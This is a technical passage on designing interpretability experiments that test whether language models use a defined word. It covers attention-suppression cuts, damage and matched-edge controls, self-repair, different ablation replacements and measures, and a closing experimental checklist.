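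Adding noise to the subject raised the probability of the answer for 22 of these prompts, and 18 of the 22 showed signs of prompt bias. For example, the model completed "the language spoken is a mixture of" with "English" or "German" whatever the place was. These cases are the equivalent, for factual prompts, of a negative score.

Eight of the prompts contained "not". GPT-2 XL completed one of them, "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", with "medicine". COUNTERFACT counts this as correct, although the sentence is false. A model could make the same mistake when defining "soldier" and write "a person who is not a soldier". The condition "is not a soldier" would get a high score because it depends on the defined word, so only the rule about truth would catch the error.

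The scenarios differed internally in ways regular enough that a small classifier, using the causal tracing results, identified the right one 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the sorting is imperfect. In GPT-2 XL, 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects matched none of the researchers' clues. Some probably came from a partial match with a famous name, such as "philosophy" for the invented Nina Schopenhauer. The method also covers only prompts that begin with the subject, which Watkins's prompt does not.

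The same sorting would work for definitions. The experimenter could ask for each definition in at least five wordings and treat an answer that appears in only one of them as a guess. Invented words such as "nonblicker" would show what the model can do with spelling alone. If "a person who is not a blicker" scores as high for "nonblicker" as "a person who is not a smoker" does for "nonsmoker", the score for "nonsmoker" is no evidence that the model has learned the word.

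### Tests of word meaning

Definitions can depend on the word and still be wrong, as Singh and colleagues found in compressed models. They tested 27 models of 0.35 to 14 billion parameters at several levels of quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so that a model fits on an ordinary computer. They asked each model to define the rare words and to use them in sentences. At about 2.6 bits per parameter, every model below 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of its correct definitions. This loss was usually several times larger than in the sentence task, which checked only whether the word appeared.

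Before compression, one model with about a billion parameters correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, it answered that "dirge" was not an English word and might be a misspelling of "dire". It still used the word in a fluent sentence about taking a dirge through Europe. The mention of "dire" almost certainly came from the spelling of "dirge", so suppressing attention to "dirge" would probably remove that mention and give this wrong answer a high score.

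Compression could also help validate the score. If the score tracks knowledge of meaning, it should fall for correct definitions as compression destroys that knowledge, and fall faster for rare words. Singh and colleagues compared rare and common words in eight models below 2 billion parameters, and all eight lost more of the rare ones. Heavy compression may also change the default, so the experimenter would have to measure it again at each compression level.

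New words offer another check, because a model can't have learned a word that didn't exist when its training data ended. *KoAGE* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well models define recently coined Korean words with and without help. It includes 46 words that appeared after all three models in one comparison were trained. All three failed to define nine of these words exactly, even with web search. At least one model could define two of the nine after seeing the word used in a sentence.

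A new word would complement a ghost token in the definition test because its pieces are ordinary tokens. A positive score for its correct definition would have to come from clues in those pieces. But if the experimenter adds an example sentence, the model can also work out the meaning from it. A word cut that hides only the word in quotation marks would leave the example visible, so the result would no longer measure stored knowledge.

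A model might also know a word's category without knowing the condition. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied related distinctions in Pythia 70m, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained classifiers to recognise from a model's internal states how two words in a prompt were related. For example, "animal" is a more general term than "dog", and "beagle" is a more specific one. In Llama 3.1, the classifiers' average accuracy over the layers was 91% for opposites but only 66% for more general terms.

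Diera and Scherp then removed the internal features most closely linked to each relation, or added them to unrelated word pairs. The signal for a more general term was easy to strengthen and hard to remove, apparently because the models encode it redundantly. The signal for a more specific term was easy to disrupt. These interventions changed the classifiers' judgements, but the researchers make no claim about what the models would write.

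If definitions behave similarly, a partial word cut might remove the condition but leave the category noun intact. For example, a model could still call a penguin a bird but no longer mention that it can't fly. The experimenter should therefore score the category noun separately, using a prompt that stops just before it.

The word cut tests whether information is necessary for a result by removing it. To test whether the information is sufficient to produce a definition, an experimenter could add it to a neutral case by copying the internal states of "civilian" into a ghost token's slot.

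## Controls that a suppression test needs

Suppressing attention to a word can change the definition a model gives even if the model wasn't using that word, or leave the definition unchanged even if it was. An experimenter needs controls to distinguish these misleading results from real evidence of whether the model used the word.

### Damage from the cut itself

In training, GPT-J could always attend to every earlier word in the text, so cutting attention may give the later layers states unlike any they learned to process. The definition of "hatred" could then get worse because the cut damaged the model in general, not because the model needs the word.

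One way to check for damage is to give the model a task that it can do without the blocked word. *Deneb-Vritra* includes such a check. Its model, Laya, scores each answer option at a marker token placed before that option. On 320 questions with misplaced names, blocking attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 lowered the share of answers that followed the name from 66.9% to 16.2%. With the original names, accuracy was 90.0% with the same attention blocked and 90.3% without blocking, so Laya could still answer questions normally.

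Accuracy held up partly because the descriptions led to the same answers as the names. With the descriptions deleted from the full set of 951 questions, the attention cut lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%. The check with the original names shows that the cut did little general damage, but not that Laya didn't use the names.

In a definition test, the experimenter could add an unrelated, unfinished sentence after the definition, such as "The capital of France is", and measure the probability of "Paris" while attention to the defined word is still suppressed. If "Paris" loses as much probability as the definition did, the suppression has probably damaged the model.

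Ghost tokens give another estimate of the damage that suppression itself causes. The model has learned nothing about them, so cutting attention to one should change the prediction mainly by disturbing the model's processing. A single ghost token can happen to make some noun more likely, so the experimenter should average over many.

### The first token

Many heads attend mostly to the first token, and blocking attention to it usually lowered the probability of the answer in the factual-recall experiments. An experimenter who blocks the first token together with a word could mistake this general effect for the effect of blocking the word.

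*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) suggests how attention to the first position arises in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. The model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and the numbers in the first position's vector vary much more than those in the others. Before computing attention, the model divides each position's state by its standard deviation. Dividing by the first position's large standard deviation brings its otherwise negative score closer to zero, which is high compared with the scores of other positions. In a long text, nearby tokens can still score higher. This explanation can't apply directly to GPT-J, which has no learned position vectors.

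Kamoda and colleagues also cite a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that the value vector of a text's first token in GPT-2 medium is 19.4 times shorter than average. A head that gives this token an attention weight of 0.9 therefore adds little to the residual stream. Blocking the token makes the head add a much larger vector, drawn from the other tokens.

The model should therefore still be able to attend to the first token in every word cut, noun cut and control cut. A separate run that blocks attention only to the first token shows how strongly the model depends on it. Watkins's prompts do not begin with the defined word, but if another prompt does, the experimenter can put a neutral sentence before the word.

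### Control edges

Even if the model still works normally, blocking attention to any word might change the definition slightly. To measure this, the experimenter blocks attention to other words in the same layers. In *Deneb-Vritra*, blocking attention from the markers to the question, the text or the other options changed the share of answers that followed the name by at most 5.9 points, whichever four layers the researchers chose.

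In one comparison, blocking attention from the markers to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the share from 66.9% to 86.2%, because the descriptions had been counteracting the misplaced names. Edges that carry competing information are therefore not neutral controls. The researchers also didn't match the number of edges across the cuts, so part of the difference between the name cut and the controls that had little effect could come from how many edges were cut.

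In a definition prompt, most of the other words are poor controls. Blocking "definition" could change the output because the model needs to know what the prompt asks for. A second quoted word, which the prompt doesn't ask about, would be a better control:

The word 'table' is short. A typical definition of 'hatred' would be '

As a control, the experimenter can stop the same token positions from attending to "table", in the same layers and heads. But heads that attend to the word being defined will probably attend less to "table" than to "hatred", so this control matches the number of blocked edges but not their attention weight, which a further control should match.

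A control needs to match more than the total weight of the blocked edges, because one strong edge matters more than several weak ones with the same total. As described earlier, blocking a source with weight $s$ changes a head's output in proportion to $\frac{s}{1-s}$. One edge with a weight of 0.9 gives a factor of 9, while nine edges with weights of 0.1 in separate heads give factors that add up to 1. It is better to match each blocked edge with another edge of similar weight in the same head and at the same reading position, leaving out the first token. If no such edge exists, the experimenter should report the mismatch.

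Matching by weight controls for the size of the disturbance, but it can't show which edges matter. In *Deneb-Vritra*, the average attention to the names in a window of layers had a correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking that attention. Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between a head's attention to the names and the effect of switching off that head was only 0.01.

### Comparing the cut with random cuts

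A single control could have an unusually small effect by luck. Repeating it with many random choices gives a null distribution, the range of effects to expect if there is nothing special about the chosen cut. If $k$ of $N$ random cuts have an effect at least as large as the real one, a standard estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is:

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + N}$$

With 100 random cuts, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

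Floro and Benedetto used matched edges and random repeats as controls. They wrote 847 pairs of prompts about 66 cultural items. One prompt in each pair included the identity associated with the item, such as an Indian person for the Holi festival, and the other replaced it with an unrelated identity. They used the difference between the model's answers to measure how strongly it linked the item to the identity.

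Cutting the associated identity's attention edges to the item weakened the link between them. In the four instruction-trained models, cutting the edges from an unrelated identity in the same prompt strengthened that link by 5.3% to 5.9%, so general damage from blocking attention probably doesn't explain the weakening.

The researchers then cut the associated identity's edges in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, 100 times per model. These cuts changed the link by 0.2% or less on average. None of the 400 cuts in this null distribution matched the effect of cutting the edges in the selected heads, which shows that the selected heads are unusual. A definition test that cuts edges in all heads has no other heads to sample, so its control would need to cut random edges instead.

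The researchers selected heads whose attention patterns distinguished the two prompts in each pair, then tested those heads on the same distinction. This circularity, which they acknowledge, is the study's weakness. They chose the heads using the instruction-trained models, but cutting the same heads also weakened the link in the base versions, which is a partly separate test.

*Deneb-Vritra* separated selection from testing more fully. It ranked components on two sets of answer options and tested the result on two others. In those tests, the cut in layers 14 to 17 lowered the share of answers that followed the name from 75.0% to 19.4%. An experimenter who searches for the best layers in a definition prompt should likewise choose them with one group of words and test them with another.

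### When later layers compensate

Even if the definition stays the same when attention to a word is suppressed, the model may normally use that word, because later components can make up for the lost information (self-repair).

McDougall and colleagues measured self-repair in GPT-2 small with sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and Mary then gives a bottle of milk to someone. The next word should be "John". Three heads do most of the work of copying "John" to the output. The researchers switched them off and measured how much each later head $c$ contributed to John's lead over Mary before the change ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). A head's share of the self-repair is:

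$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two copy-suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair. With the copying heads switched off, the model predicted "John" less strongly, so these two heads had less to suppress. Other heads did not oppose "John" much in the intact model but began to support it once the copying heads were off. The 39% is a share of the self-repair in this one task, so it doesn't mean the two heads restored 39% of the model's performance.

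*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a more general account of self-repair. It argues that most self-repair comes from components that already oppose a signal in the intact model. When the signal is removed, their opposition disappears too, which looks as if they were compensating for the loss. According to the paper, the most systematic earlier study, by Rushing and Nanda, had concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

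They asked four instruction-trained models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed the activity of these neurons in steps, where $\lambda = 1$ is the normal value, $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between the values for the true and false versions of a statement, and $\lambda = -1$ is the value for the opposite version. For a later component $r$, the contribution to the correct answer followed a straight line:

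$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the altered neurons. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which supports the correct answer more as the original signal weakens, and one with a positive $\gamma_r$ is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and of these 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One neuron in Gemma 2 lowered the correct answer's lead by 2.1 in the intact model, but raised it by 3.9 once the researchers reversed the signal strongly enough.

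The researchers chose the 81 components because their output promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. But in GPT-2 small, on the kind of sentence McDougall and colleagues used, seven of the ten later heads also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

A suppression test should probably weaken attention to the defined word in steps as well as block it. If the compensation comes from counterweights, it should grow smoothly as attention falls. A sudden change in a token's logit would suggest that another mechanism has become active.

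Compensation can also depend on the kind of cut. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia 410m, one at a time. The backup heads' response grew, while copy suppression fell almost to zero. When the researchers removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected backup heads, those heads did not respond in the same way. Compensation after removing whole heads may therefore be a poor guide to compensation after cutting edges.

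The same study identifies repair by comparing the actual output with a baseline in which the later components don't respond. An experimenter can do this for definitions by applying the cut but keeping the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their values from the intact run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word cut lowers the logit of "feeling" by 2.0 with the later outputs fixed and by 0.5 when they can respond. Later components have made up for 1.5 of the lost 2.0, or 75%. This baseline combines states from two runs, so it needs the same controls for damage as any other intervention.

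Floro and Benedetto treat their results as a lower bound because they measured the link after any self-repair. A small drop after a word cut is also a lower bound on the direct contribution of the blocked edges, if counterweights have more effect than relays. A strong relay can make the total drop larger than that contribution.

### Different replacements and different measures

Experiments that remove the same information in different ways can reach different conclusions. Ahmad and colleagues show why for a neuron with activity $a$ on one version of a statement and $a'$ on the opposite version. If the experimenter sets the neuron to $v$, the resulting position on their scale is:

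$$\lambda = \frac{a + a' - 2v}{a' - a}$$

Suppose the neuron's activity is 8 for the true version and 2 for the false one. Setting it to their average, 5, gives $\lambda = 0$ and removes the difference between the two versions. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -1.67$, which pushes the neuron below its normal value for the false version. A researcher could describe either experiment as removing the neuron, but only setting it to the average makes it neutral.

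The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter so much. When *Deneb-Vritra* replaced the outputs of ten heads with their averages, the model followed the misplaced name on 66.9% of the test questions. Replacing the outputs with zeros gave 65.0%.

If a definition fails after only one of the ways of hiding a word described earlier, the replacement may be responsible.

The measure of success matters too. *Deneb-Vritra* cites a 2023 paper by Zhang and Nanda on copying internal states, which showed that the choice of measure and of replacement can change the conclusion. For example, suppose a word cut lowers the probability of one condition from 0.60 to 0.30 and that of another from 0.010 to 0.001. The first condition loses more probability (0.30 against 0.009), but the second loses more log probability (2.30 nats against 0.69). A study of which words matter most could therefore produce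 different rankings depending on the measure.

Timkey and Linzen got conflicting results from two measures when they redirected four attention heads in GPT-2 small that normally attend from a verb to its subject. For comparison, they did the same with 500 random sets of four other heads. They used 48 sentences with openings such as "The woman by the window is".

The first measure compared "amused", a possible next word that suits the woman, with "dusty", which suits the window. The second tested whether redirecting the heads changed predictions across the whole vocabulary in the same way as replacing "The woman is" with "The window is".

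The researchers then resampled the sentences and the random sets 100,000 times. They had set a 5% limit on the share of samples in which the random heads could have a larger effect than the selected heads. The share was 12.32% by the first measure and 3.46% by the second, so only the second measure distinguished the selected heads from random ones.

An experimenter should choose one main measure for definitions before seeing the results. The score for the whole condition, defined earlier, is a good choice, and the change across the whole vocabulary can be a secondary measure.

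### Necessary and sufficient information

Suppressing attention tests whether information is necessary, while restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient, so the two tests can give different results. Suppose GPT-J can get "feeling" from the state at either "hatred" or the closing quotation mark. Blocking one would change little, because the other is enough, but copying either state into a prompt about a ghost token could produce "feeling". If the model instead needs two pieces of information together, such as the meaning of "hatred" and the request for a definition, blocking either would ruin the result, and restoring only one would not repair it.

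| Effect of the cut | Effect of restoring the state | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Definition fails | Definition returns | The model needs the state, and the rest of the prompt supplies everything else |
| Definition fails | No recovery | The model also needs information from elsewhere |
| Little change | Definition returns | The state is enough, but the model has another route or compensates |
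| Little change | No recovery | There is no sign that the model uses the state at this depth |

*Deneb-Vritra* ran both tests. After copying states between runs, the researchers measured how much of the correct option's lead came back:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{misplaced}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{misplaced}}}$$

Here $m$ is the correct option's margin over the strongest alternative. On the questions used for selection, copying the markers' states restored 4% of $m$ at layer 12, 41% at layer 15 and 90% at layer 16. Blocking attention to the names had the most effect in layers 14 to 19, so both tests point to the same part of the model.

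In a definition test, copying the state of "civilian" into a ghost token's slot one layer at a time would complement the word cut. Copying the state at the last position as well would show when the information arrives there. Copying and the word cut create unusual states in different ways, so good results from both would be stronger evidence than a good result from one alone.

A claim that every edge in a set is necessary can also be circular, if the experimenter built the set by pruning the unnecessary edges. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal produces a chosen impairment, then pruned the heads that were not needed. For 4,484 of the 4,600 heads in the pruned sets, leaving that one head out of the removal undid the impairment. The paper notes that this follows largely from the pruning. In the 50 sets with two or more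 heads, removing any one head alone did not cause the impairment.

Neither test measures everything the model has learned about a word. In Floro and Benedetto's study, the instruction-trained Gemma 2 9B chose the associated identity in 89% of direct prompts about the association, but in only 26% of prompts where the same association should have guided a decision. A model could similarly use what it has learned about "civilian" in another task but not in Watkins's prompt.

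### Fixing predictions in advance

It is easy to explain a cut's effect after seeing it, so *Deneb-Vritra* set numerical predictions before running its experiments. Nine of the 12 scorable predictions failed.

For instance, they expected blocking the names in the first eight layers to reduce the model's reliance on them by at least 15 points. The reduction was at most 0.6 points, and the large effect appeared in the middle layers. If they had tested only the early layers, they might have concluded that the names hardly mattered. They also expected ten heads to account for at least half the total effect, but the top ten accounted for 29%. No third party recorded when they made the predictions, so readers have to trust their account of the timing.

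All three of the 2026 studies with matched or random comparisons are preprints. Of the three, *Deneb-Vritra* is the furthest from a definition test. Its model, Laya, is an encoder, so tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and it scores options instead of writing text. A language model generated all the questions. The study is therefore a better guide to experimental design than to the layers or effect sizes to expect in GPT-J.

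### A checklist for a definition test

The numbers below are suggestions. For a result near 50%, 200 independent words give a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Prompts about the same word are not independent, so the experimenter should average their results first, as Floro and Benedetto did when they reduced 847 pairs to 66 item averages.

| Item | Suggested choice |
|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J for comparison with factual recall, Pythia 2.8b for its contradictory definition of the centroid, and GPT-2 small for its known copy-suppressing heads |
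| Real words | 100 to choose the layers and 200 others for the test, all defined well by the intact model, with varied conditions that differ from its default |
| Stand-ins | 100 ghost tokens at a normal distance from the centroid, and 50 invented words |
| Prompts | Five wordings for each word, which gives 1,000 prompts for the 200 test words |
| Cuts | Intact, word cut, noun cut and both, with the first token open, plus narrower and partial word cuts |
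| Control edges | An unrelated quoted word, and at least 100 random sets of edges matched in number and weight, in the same layers and heads |
| Check for damage | The probability of an easy, unrelated fact with the cut in place |
| Check that the cut works | A repeat of the known drop from blocking the subject in factual prompts, using the same code |
| Check for compensation | The effect with later components fixed, compared with the effect when they can respond |
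| Test of sufficiency | The state of a real word copied into a ghost token's slot, layer by layer |
| Main measure | The change in the log probability of the whole condition, averaged for each word |
| Predictions | The expected direction, smallest meaningful effect and range of layers for each cut, with a public timestamp and a statement of which results would count against the hypothesis |
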